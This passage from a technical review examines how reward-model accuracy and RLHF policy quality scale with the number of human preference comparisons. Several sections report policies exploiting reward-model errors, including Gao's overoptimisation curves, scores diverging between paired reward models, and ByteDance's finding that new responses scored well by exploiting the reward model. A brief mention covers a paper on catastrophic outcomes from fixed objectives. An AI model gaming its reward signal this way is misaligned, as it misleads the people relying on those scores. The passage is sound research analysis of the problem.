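| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of labels, accuracy differed by eight points across the datasets. Accuracy was higher with SHP than with the two datasets that emphasise safety, even though SHP had smaller margins, and SHP's connectivity to the test pairs was much higher. But PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, so margins and connectivity don't fully predict accuracy. With only four datasets, other differences between them could also matter.

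*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the benefit of clear preferences in another way. With no assumption about clarity, it bounds the quality lost by the cube root of the squared error in the scores. In the limit where the best response always wins clearly, the bound is the squared error itself, so cutting that error to an eighth cuts the bound to an eighth instead of a half. These bounds apply to any method of fitting the scores.

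### Pairs built from the best of many responses

Developers can widen the margins by changing how they build pairs. In one common method, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this method has opposite effects on margin and connectivity.

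In the version easiest to analyse, the rejected response is a separate random draw. The learned score gap between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the median then grows by about 0.6 with each extra candidate. But as the number of candidates, N, rises, almost every preferred response comes from the very top of the quality range, so the dataset contains few comparisons between middling responses and its connectivity can shrink exponentially.

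A large N should therefore help when labels are scarce and matter less, or even hurt, when they are plentiful. On artificial data, a larger N improved accuracy in small datasets. With 8,192 labels or more, ordinary pairs did at least as well, and at 131,072 labels they beat best-of-8 pairs by up to ten percentage points. With real prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 labels with N = 16 matched 8,192 labels with N = 2. A large N did not hurt accuracy there, even in the largest datasets.

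The fourfold saving in labels may not save any human work. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 labels would take 30,720 comparisons, while the ordinary pairs take 8,192. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best of N responses takes at most log₂ N comparisons, which is four for 16 responses, but log₂ N is the number of rounds in the tournament, not the number of matches. Even at four comparisons per label, the total would be 8,192, the same as for the ordinary pairs. The method saves work only if people can spot the best of 16 at a glance, which may be possible with images but not with long answers.

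The mix of candidates also matters. The margin between two responses grows faster when more candidates fall between them in quality. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiment on safety data, adding low-scoring candidates improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. Developers who generate pairs only with their best model may therefore get few comparisons near the line between harmful and acceptable responses.

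### Fitting scores or differences

Some datasets contain a numerical score for each response. A developer can fit these scores directly, or fit the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the same data.

Suppose a rater scores two answers to an easy question 9 and 7, and two answers to a hard question 5 and 3. A model fit directly to the scores must also fit the four-point gap between the questions, which is irrelevant to choosing an answer. Taking the difference within each pair gives 2 in both cases and removes that gap, but it also discards information from comparisons across prompts. If the responses to each prompt are nearly alike in the respects that matter, their differences contain little information.

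Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better for linear models. In simulations without shifts between prompts, direct fitting did better whenever there was anything to learn from the differences. With large enough shifts, fitting differences did better. They also compared the methods on 800 prompts with responses from a small Llama model, scored by each of three reward models. Fitting differences was clearly better for all three once each prompt had at least 64 scored responses, and with 512 it reduced the quality lost by 10% to 24%.

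Human datasets rarely have 64 responses per prompt, and InstructGPT's had four to nine. Lee and colleagues also fitted differences between numbers, and did not settle whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley-Terry training. They studied how to use scores a developer already has, and did not address whether people are more consistent when they give scores or comparisons.

Their analysis separates the number of prompts from the number of responses per prompt. When the learner chooses from a finite set of reward functions, part of the error bound shrinks only as prompts are added. Extra responses to a prompt average out the noise for that prompt but may provide little information about new prompts. By this reasoning, a reward model trained on the 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues built from 1,000 prompts could handle unfamiliar requests less well than one trained on the same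 number of comparisons spread over more prompts.

### Why the bounds give rates and not counts

The number of labels the linear bound requires varies widely with its inputs. Suppose that C is 1, the reward model uses 4,096 features, and the developer will accept an error of 0.5 in the score gaps. The bound then requires about 262,000 labels if every pair is close to a tie, and about 52 million if the largest score gap is 4. Nobody knows the value of C, and changing it from 1 to 3 would multiply both figures by nine. Yet Pukdee and colleagues' linear models reached 74% to 82% accuracy with 10,000 labels each.

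One likely reason is that d overstates how much there is to learn. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually vary along far fewer than d directions. If only 100 directions mattered, the bound would fall about 40-fold. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a case where comparisons among just 80 images were enough to train a network with 5.9 million parameters. On new images, the network scored 0.92 on a ranking measure where chance gives 0.5. But nobody can determine a model's effective number of directions before training it.

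Large reward models are also not linear. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features, but developers usually retrain the whole network. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to other reward functions, but the extended bound includes a term that does not shrink with more labels, and they leave removing it as an open problem. They also assume that the policy always picks the top-scoring response, while PPO adjusts a pretrained model gradually.

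Luo and colleagues do cover deep networks, but their bound shrinks very slowly when the reward depends on many inputs. They assume only that the true reward is a smooth function of d inputs, and the main term in their bound shrinks as n^(−β/(d+2β)), where n is the number of labels and β measures the smoothness. With ten inputs and β = 2, halving that term takes 128 times as many labels. With 4,096 inputs it takes 2^2050 times as many, a number with more than 600 digits. Since real reward models learn from thousands of labels, human preferences must be far simpler than the hardest smooth functions to learn, at least in terms of the features that pretraining provides.

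Other proofs for neural networks add conditions that developers don't check. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that most of the network's weights are zero, that the weights are limited in size, and that preferences are never too close to unanimous. Many analyses also treat the pairs as independent, although pairs that share a response are not. Kadıoğlu and colleagues don't assume independence, but they do assume that the features follow a normal distribution. They prove that, for N items with d features each, a number of comparisons proportional to dN log³N/ε² is enough to reach an error of ε.

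Theoretical rates can also overstate how quickly error falls as comparisons are added. In Pukdee and colleagues' test with artificial preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, increasing the number of comparisons 1,024-fold reduced the error in the scores only about 2.5-fold, whereas a 1/√n rate would have reduced it 32-fold. A developer who wants a usable count therefore has to train reward models on several amounts of real data and measure how quickly they improve.

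## Learning curves on human labels

Stiennon and colleagues measured learning curves on their comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of the training data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 added little more than three points. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points, roughly as much as tripling the number of labels. With all the data, the model with 6.7 billion parameters predicted choices nearly as well as a single person could.

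### A formula for one dataset

Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether to invest in a larger dataset or in larger models. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the accuracy on their helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would score 72%. Bai and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, and the predicted gains are 2.3 times larger if it is the natural logarithm than if it is base 10.

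| Change | Gain with natural logarithm | Gain with base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many comparisons | 1.04 points | 0.45 points |
| 100 times as many comparisons | 6.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Twice as many parameters | 0.49 points | 0.21 points |

The logarithm is probably natural, as is usual in machine learning. That reading also gives almost the same gain per doubling as Stiennon and colleagues found, though on a different task with different annotators.

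The two studies differ on how much model size matters. In the formula, doubling the comparisons gains as much as multiplying the parameters by 4.4, whichever base is correct. For the Reddit summaries, enlarging the model was more effective than adding comparisons. A developer therefore can't assume that the trade-off between labels and parameters on one task will hold on another.

If accuracy rises one percentage point each time the number of comparisons doubles, each further point costs twice as much as the one before. If a comparison takes two minutes and annotators earn $25 an hour, going from 80,000 comparisons to 160,000 costs about $67,000, and the next point costs about $133,000. With natural logarithms, the formula gives a 52-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 71.5% with 80,000 comparisons, 75% with 800,000 and 78.4% with 8 million. The last two figures are extrapolations, since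 the formula was fitted to fewer than 100,000 helpfulness comparisons. The formula also has no upper limit, whereas disagreement between annotators keeps real accuracy well below 100%.

Bai and colleagues found that the fit did not hold on other data. Trends were less regular when they mixed in comparisons from workers who were trying to provoke harmful responses. On Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, behaviour changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues found no simple formula for it. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries.

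### Meta's curve up to 1.4 million comparisons

*Llama 2* extends the range much further. Meta retrained reward models of several sizes as weekly batches increased its own collection from 5,561 comparisons to 1,418,091, or eight doublings. Accuracy had not levelled off by the end. The curve excludes the public datasets that brought Meta's total to 2.9 million comparisons.

Part of the rise may have come from the kind of comparisons Meta added, not just the number. The test set combined 1,000 held-out examples from every batch, and later batches contained harder prompts and responses from newer models. A reward model trained only on the early batches was therefore tested partly on kinds of examples missing from its training data. Each new batch made the training data more similar to the test set as well as larger.

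Meta's final helpfulness model scored 63.2% on its own test set, well below the 72% in Bai and colleagues' formula, despite having far more labels. The difficulty of the pairs probably explains much of this. When annotators had called one response "significantly better", the model ranked the same response higher 80.7% of the time. When they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure, the figure was 54.7%, barely above chance. Near ties became much more common as Llama 2 improved, because annotators were choosing between two good responses. Replacing clear preferences with near ties in a fifth of the test pairs would cut accuracy by about five points, cancelling the gain from five doublings of the data. Accuracy figures from different datasets therefore don't show which developer had enough labels.

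### Newer curves

Held-out accuracy can stay flat while a reward model is still learning. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on increasingly large portions of MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. They trained on one annotator's label per pair, tested against the majority judgment, and averaged the results over 30 runs. After they removed ties, the full training set contained about 5,800 comparisons.

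| Approximate number of comparisons | Accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 33.2% |
| 1,160 | 71.9% | 69.1% | 37.7% |
| 2,900 | 71.2% | 74.6% | 46.2% |
| 5,800 | 70.9% | 78.4% | 52.6% |

Judging by the held-out pairs alone, a developer would have stopped at about 1,000 comparisons, but the next 4,600 added 15 points on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. This may be because the Llama model had already been through Meta's preference training, so it needed few labels to predict ordinary choices but more to judge unfamiliar, harder cases. The larger training sets also included more annotators, because Kaufmann and colleagues added each person's labels as a block, so the gains may come partly from the greater variety of people. Training for two passes over the data instead of three raised held-out accuracy from 71.8%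 to 74.2%, which suggests that the third pass overfitted individual annotators' choices.

The paper's method also uses the strength of each preference. When strength was measured by how much the four annotators agreed, the method matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four judgements per pair, so the total human work was greater. Response time takes less work to collect and can also indicate strength, since quick answers often reflect clear preferences. Using response time lowered the RewardBench 2 score to 47.2%, about the same as using random strengths. The recorded times included writing justifications and answering other questions, which probably obscured any useful signal.

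In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to train a system that predicts, from the prompt alone, which of 130 language models would win on it. The system therefore can't score individual responses as a reward model does. Its loss on 41,507 held-out votes kept falling as they added votes and increased its size from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

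Only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts concern the database language SQL. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking of models on SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which would require collecting around a million votes overall. A general learning curve averages over all topics, so it can level off while a reward model still has very few examples of a topic that matters to some users.

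### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Votes on public forums can supply 15 million human comparisons, more than any developer has reported buying. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, paired answers to the same post and treated the one with more net upvotes as preferred. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. StackExchange pairs gave the highest RewardBench score, 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, which means that much of what the model learned from answers about mathematics carried over to other subjects.

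Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources. The results differed sharply between three kinds of test.

Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that looks good but contains a planted error, misses the point or leaves something out. For all three models, loss on these tests followed a power law, falling by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of the data. Reward models that rate polished but wrong answers above good ones may therefore simply need more training data.

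Objective tests, such as mathematics, coding and science questions, have a known right answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on some of the harder ones. Only the 72-billion model improved on all. For tasks like these, a developer with a small model could add more labels of this kind and see no benefit.

In subjective tests, the correct answer is the response that people, or an AI judge standing in for them, like better. Wang and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, expert judgements from HelpSteer2 and judgements by GPT-4. At every model size, loss on these tests soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

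### Style as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was distorting the subjective results. Early in training, the model correctly predicted forum users' preferences in 82% of pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then hardly changed on the pairs where the longer answer won, but rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training pairs where the shorter one won. The model had quickly learned that longer answers usually win, and it used most of the later data to learn the exceptions.

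This progress can count against a reward model if the test's judges favour long, heavily formatted responses. To check, Wang and colleagues measured each response's length and counted its lists, headings and bold passages. They then predicted each verdict from the reward model's scores and the differences in style, so that a model was no longer penalised for ignoring style.

The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators had followed guidelines, but it made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 judgements. It also put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on the two human test sets. Loss still didn't fall as the training data grew. Style therefore explains why larger models seemed no better, but not why more data didn't help. Wang and colleagues leave that question open, but they suspect further conflicts between what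 forum users and the test judges value.

The kind of label may partly explain why these results differ. Frick and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes and predicted other Chatbot Arena votes, and more data kept helping. Wang and colleagues trained on StackExchange votes, which come from people judging answers on a specialist forum, and their curves were flat. This shows that more votes of that kind don't improve predictions of what chatbot users like, but more labels from chatbot users might still help.

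The number of useful pairs also depended on the judge when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses from a small language model. On Alpaca Eval, a benchmark whose AI judge tends to favor longer responses, results with the 72-billion-parameter reward model peaked after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, they kept improving up to 10 million pairs. The estimated amount of useful data therefore differed by a factor of about 17 between two reasonable definitions of a good response.

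### Fewer labels after pretraining

Training on forum votes can also prepare a reward model to learn from a smaller set of purpose-made labels. Bai and colleagues first trained their reward models on pairs made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on their own comparisons. Their formula therefore describes models already trained on other comparisons, and a developer who skips that step may need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

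Wang and colleagues tested the benefit with three datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. They describe all three as human preference data, although GPT-4 labeled the second, UltraFeedback. They trained two reward models on each dataset, one starting from an ordinary language model and the other from the model pretrained on forum votes. The averages below are for the 72-billion-parameter model on eight objective tests, and the last two columns give its accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes. All the figures include the adjustment for style.

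| Dataset | Pairs | Objective tests, no pretraining | Objective tests, pretrained | Human votes, no pretraining | Human votes, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.7% | 74.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 72.2% | 75.5% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 78.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Pretraining added 5.2 points on the objective tests with the smallest dataset, 3.3 with the middle one and 0.8 with the largest. With pretraining, 7,000 pairs beat 100,000 without it but didn't match 800,000. The three datasets differ in their prompts and annotators, so size can't explain all the differences between rows. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compare preference datasets by label noise and information content as well as scale.

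The gains were less consistent on the adversarial and safety tests. Pretraining raised the 72-billion-parameter model's average on the adversarial tests by about three points with HelpSteer2 but slightly lowered it with the two larger datasets. Safety results were mixed. StackExchange users rarely vote on whether an assistant should refuse a dangerous request, so developers probably still need labels made for that purpose.

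Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million forum pairs, and the next 10 million added less. Wang and colleagues also used a pretrained reward model in their company's own RLHF process. Scores on the company's internal benchmarks were between 1 point (open questions) and 8 points (code) higher than with an otherwise similar reward model without the pretraining.

Other researchers have tried pretraining on data that needs no votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy, using examples that programs can generate in any quantity. The model then learns from people's rankings which differences matter. *WildReward* (2026) instead draws human judgements from the feedback people give in ordinary chatbot conversations. Its reward models matched or beat conventional ones on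 several benchmarks without any pairs from paid annotators.

### From accuracy to the trained policy

Experiments with trained policies give reasons to doubt the claim in *Llama 2* that improving a reward model's accuracy directly improves the chat model, all else being equal.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, optimizing some much more heavily than others, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less even as the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements. The reward model was the same throughout, so its held-out accuracy could not have revealed the change.

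Policy training favours responses that the reward model ranks less accurately. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they tested only pairs in which both responses scored highly. Good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the reward model's training data contains fewer of them. A learning curve averages over all held-out pairs, most of which may be easier than the comparisons that matter late in policy training.

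To test how long reward model scores stay reliable during policy training, Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Because both halves came from the same pool of workers, the test could not detect errors that the two reward models shared, so the true quality of the responses may have stopped improving earlier.

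Better reward models can also make only a small difference to the policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that more data and more varied data improved reward models, but that larger reward models improved policy training only modestly. Larger policies also benefited less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same. The prompts used to train the policy can separately limit its performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% and then 50% made the policy worse overall, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. A developer short of good prompts would gain little from buying more comparisons.

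To find out how many comparisons a policy needs, researchers would have to train policies on several dataset sizes, each to several degrees, and have people judge all the results. Five dataset sizes and five degrees of training would give 25 policies. At 600 votes each, enough to detect a 55% preference reliably, the evaluation alone would take 15,000 human judgements, nearly as many as WebGPT used for training. Aouad and colleagues instead used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, which let them vary the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

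## Experiments in which a model plays the human judge

A gold reward model makes experiments of this size practical. It is a large reward model, trained on human labels and then frozen, whose scores researchers treat as the true quality of a response. They train smaller reward models, called proxies, on labels it generates. Generating these labels takes only computing time, and researchers can check the true score at every stage of a search. With human judges, each check would take hundreds of new judgements.

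Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored about half a standard deviation above average. From 100 responses, the proxy picked a rambling answer about a tornado. This answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 versus 0.48). Results for a single question fluctuate like this, while averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

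### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. Each label favored the response that the gold model scored higher, so the labels contained no random error.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss down to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, with no change in the gold scores of the responses the proxies picked. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655 and clearly improved the gold scores. The proxies therefore needed new comparisons, not just more training steps.

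Larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up. The threshold probably also depends on the starting model's previous training. Kaufmann and colleagues' Llama model, which Meta had already trained on preferences, reached 71% accuracy after about 580 comparisons. A developer starting from a recent chat model may therefore need far fewer than 2,000 labels to beat chance.

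Beyond the threshold, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues describe each curve with two constants:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constant α measures how quickly the search improves responses at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors build up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β ln d), and the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

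The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxies but less regularly with the size of the dataset, so Gao and colleagues could not give a formula for the effect of more labels. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to best-of-N optimization, whether the low loss comes from more labels or more parameters.

### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm of the data

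Aouad and colleagues propose a formula for the missing relationship. They start from a simplified model with a huge pool of possible responses, whose true scores are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs for comparison without knowing any scores. When a new prompt arrives, the policy picks a suitable response using what the comparisons revealed. It can move no further than a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the scores. The average gain over the starting policy then has a ceiling:

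gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities in braces sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer could gain by searching harder. If the logarithm is smaller, only more comparisons can raise the limit.

The proof handles the two limits separately. For K, it uses the fact that the starting policy's responses have scores spread along the bell curve, and that a policy close to it cannot pick mostly from the top end. A standard inequality from information theory gives, for any positive number t:

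gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

A small t makes the first term large and a large t makes the second term large. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). An average gain of 2σ therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 2, and a gain of 4σ requires at least 8.

The proof handles M by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a new prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so those are only of average quality in expectation. At best, it picks the top response among the 2pM that were compared. The highest of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, and the added 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an unlabelled response. This step gives the policy the exact score of every compared response, so the ceiling would be the same if annotators gave exact scores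 instead of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve the same kind of growth. With M comparisons, they compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses. The policy then draws about e^K of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and picks the highest-ranked one. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons each won. Errors average out as the number of opponents grows, so the noise reduces the guaranteed gain but not the growth rate.

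Suppose that p is 0.01, so that one labelled response in a hundred suits a new prompt. The ceiling then rises slowly:

| Comparisons | Suitable labelled responses (at most, on average) | Ceiling on the gain | KL divergence at which data becomes the limit | Best-of-N with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 2.9σ | 4.1 | N ≈ 165 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 3.6σ | 6.4 | N ≈ 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 | N ≈ 16,000 |
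| 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 4.7σ | 11.0 | N ≈ 160,000 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 45%. At two minutes per comparison and $25 an hour, it raises the labeling cost from $2,500 to $250,000.

Nobody has measured p, how widely a comparison applies beyond its own prompt. It enters the ceiling only through the product pM, so making each comparison apply to ten times as many prompts raises the ceiling as much as collecting ten times as many comparisons. When p is small, the ceiling is also far above the gain that the proof shows is achievable. With p = 0.01, the guarantee starts at 80,000 comparisons. At 300,000, the large-dataset formula for the achievable gain gives about 2.0σ, less than half the ceiling.

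The model's least realistic assumption is that scores are independent, so judging one response reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models use judgments of one response to help score others, so they could exceed the ceiling in the table. The formula is more useful for predicting the shape of the curve, which an experiment can check.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena's data and used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 600 responses to each. They formed 300 pairs per prompt and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to judge them. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of N responses to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses available for each, and found the N at which its picks had the highest average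 score from the 70-billion-parameter model.

They fitted four curves to these peaks, each with two adjustable constants. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, for some of the combinations they tested. In the rows marked "tilting", they gave more weight to responses with higher proxy scores instead of using best-of-N. This weighting approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

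| Proxy | Labels | Search | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results are clearly inconsistent with gains proportional to M or √M, but they distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve, √(log M), fits significantly better for the two larger proxies and is statistically tied with log M for the smallest. When the smallest proxy's labels are noisy, log M fits slightly better. The practical difference is small: under log M, every tenfold increase in comparisons adds the same amount, while under √(log M), going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds about 11%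 less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. The learning curves on human labels also rise roughly with the logarithm of the data, gaining about one point of accuracy per doubling.

For the noisy labels, the judge picked each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of its verdicts differed from the noiseless ones. At that rate, two independent sets of verdicts would agree on at most 66% of pairs, compared with about 73% for InstructGPT's annotators. The curve therefore keeps its shape under more random disagreement than careful annotators produce. It also kept its shape when the scores were not normally distributed. On the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

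The larger datasets also had more prompts and more proxy updates. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. They updated the proxy once per 600 comparisons, so it was updated once with the smallest dataset and 500 times with the largest. Gao and colleagues' repeated passes suggest that the extra updates alone would not explain the improvement, but the extra prompts might.

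Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions to compare the effects of adding prompts and adding responses. They varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question, then had the reward model pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. For training sets of equal size, adding questions consistently worked better than adding solutions. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not fully apply to preferences, but it agrees with Lee and colleagues' theoretical argument for spreading labels over more prompts.

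### How hard to optimise on a given dataset

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of pM, so multiplying the number of comparisons by ten justifies adding about 2.3 to the budget, whatever p is. For best-of-N, that increase allows roughly ten times as many candidates. A developer who has found with human judges that best-of-50 works best after 5,000 comparisons could try best-of-500 after 50,000. The developer should not use the same budget for PPO, which uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

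The formula gives the point where further search stops helping, but not how much harm it does beyond that point. In the proof, the policy uses the best possible estimates of the scores, so extra search is wasted but harmless. Real proxies have errors that the search exploits, which is why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In a more severe version of this result, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that sufficiently capable systems pursuing a fixed objective tend, under certain conditions, to produce catastrophic outcomes, while limiting their capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

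The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not improve the results from a given dataset. When Gao and colleagues varied this penalty in PPO, policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold scores regardless of the penalty's size, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

It helps to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula for reinforcement learning that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

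In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below that of the starting policy. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive even when the proxy had learned only from the newest batch. That batch was no larger than the first, so the improvement came from which responses the gold model compared rather than how many. Training on all four batches together worked best. Improvements slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

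Aouad and colleagues' proof does not cover this kind of collection, because it assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without any information about the scores. Collecting labels this way may greatly reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a simulated judge and matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000 labels collected online.

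### More prompts without more comparisons

Adding more unlabelled prompts to policy training may not make up for a shortage of comparisons. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts and tested them on tasks with known answers, so they needed no gold model. Scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then almost levelled off, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

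Sampling more responses to each prompt had a similarly limited effect. Going from 4 responses per prompt to 16 raised the average over five benchmarks from 52.3% to 53.0% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and from 53.5% to 53.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one. With the larger reward model, the average gain from RLHF on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate rewards may be one reason RLHF does not scale well.

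*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from ByteDance, reports that adding 5 million prompts to an existing million brought no improvement. The reward model compared each new response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, many were worse than the reference and had scored well by exploiting the reward model. Adding only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores improved the policy, though larger shares made it worse.

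How long test scores kept rising during training depended on the source of the reward. On tasks that a program could check, scores rose throughout. With a reward model that was given the correct answer, they rose for about 2,800 steps. Without a correct answer, they rose for about 2,100 steps and then fell. New prompts give the policy more chances to earn reward but contain no new information about what people prefer, so they cannot correct a reward model's mistakes.

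### What a simulated judge leaves out

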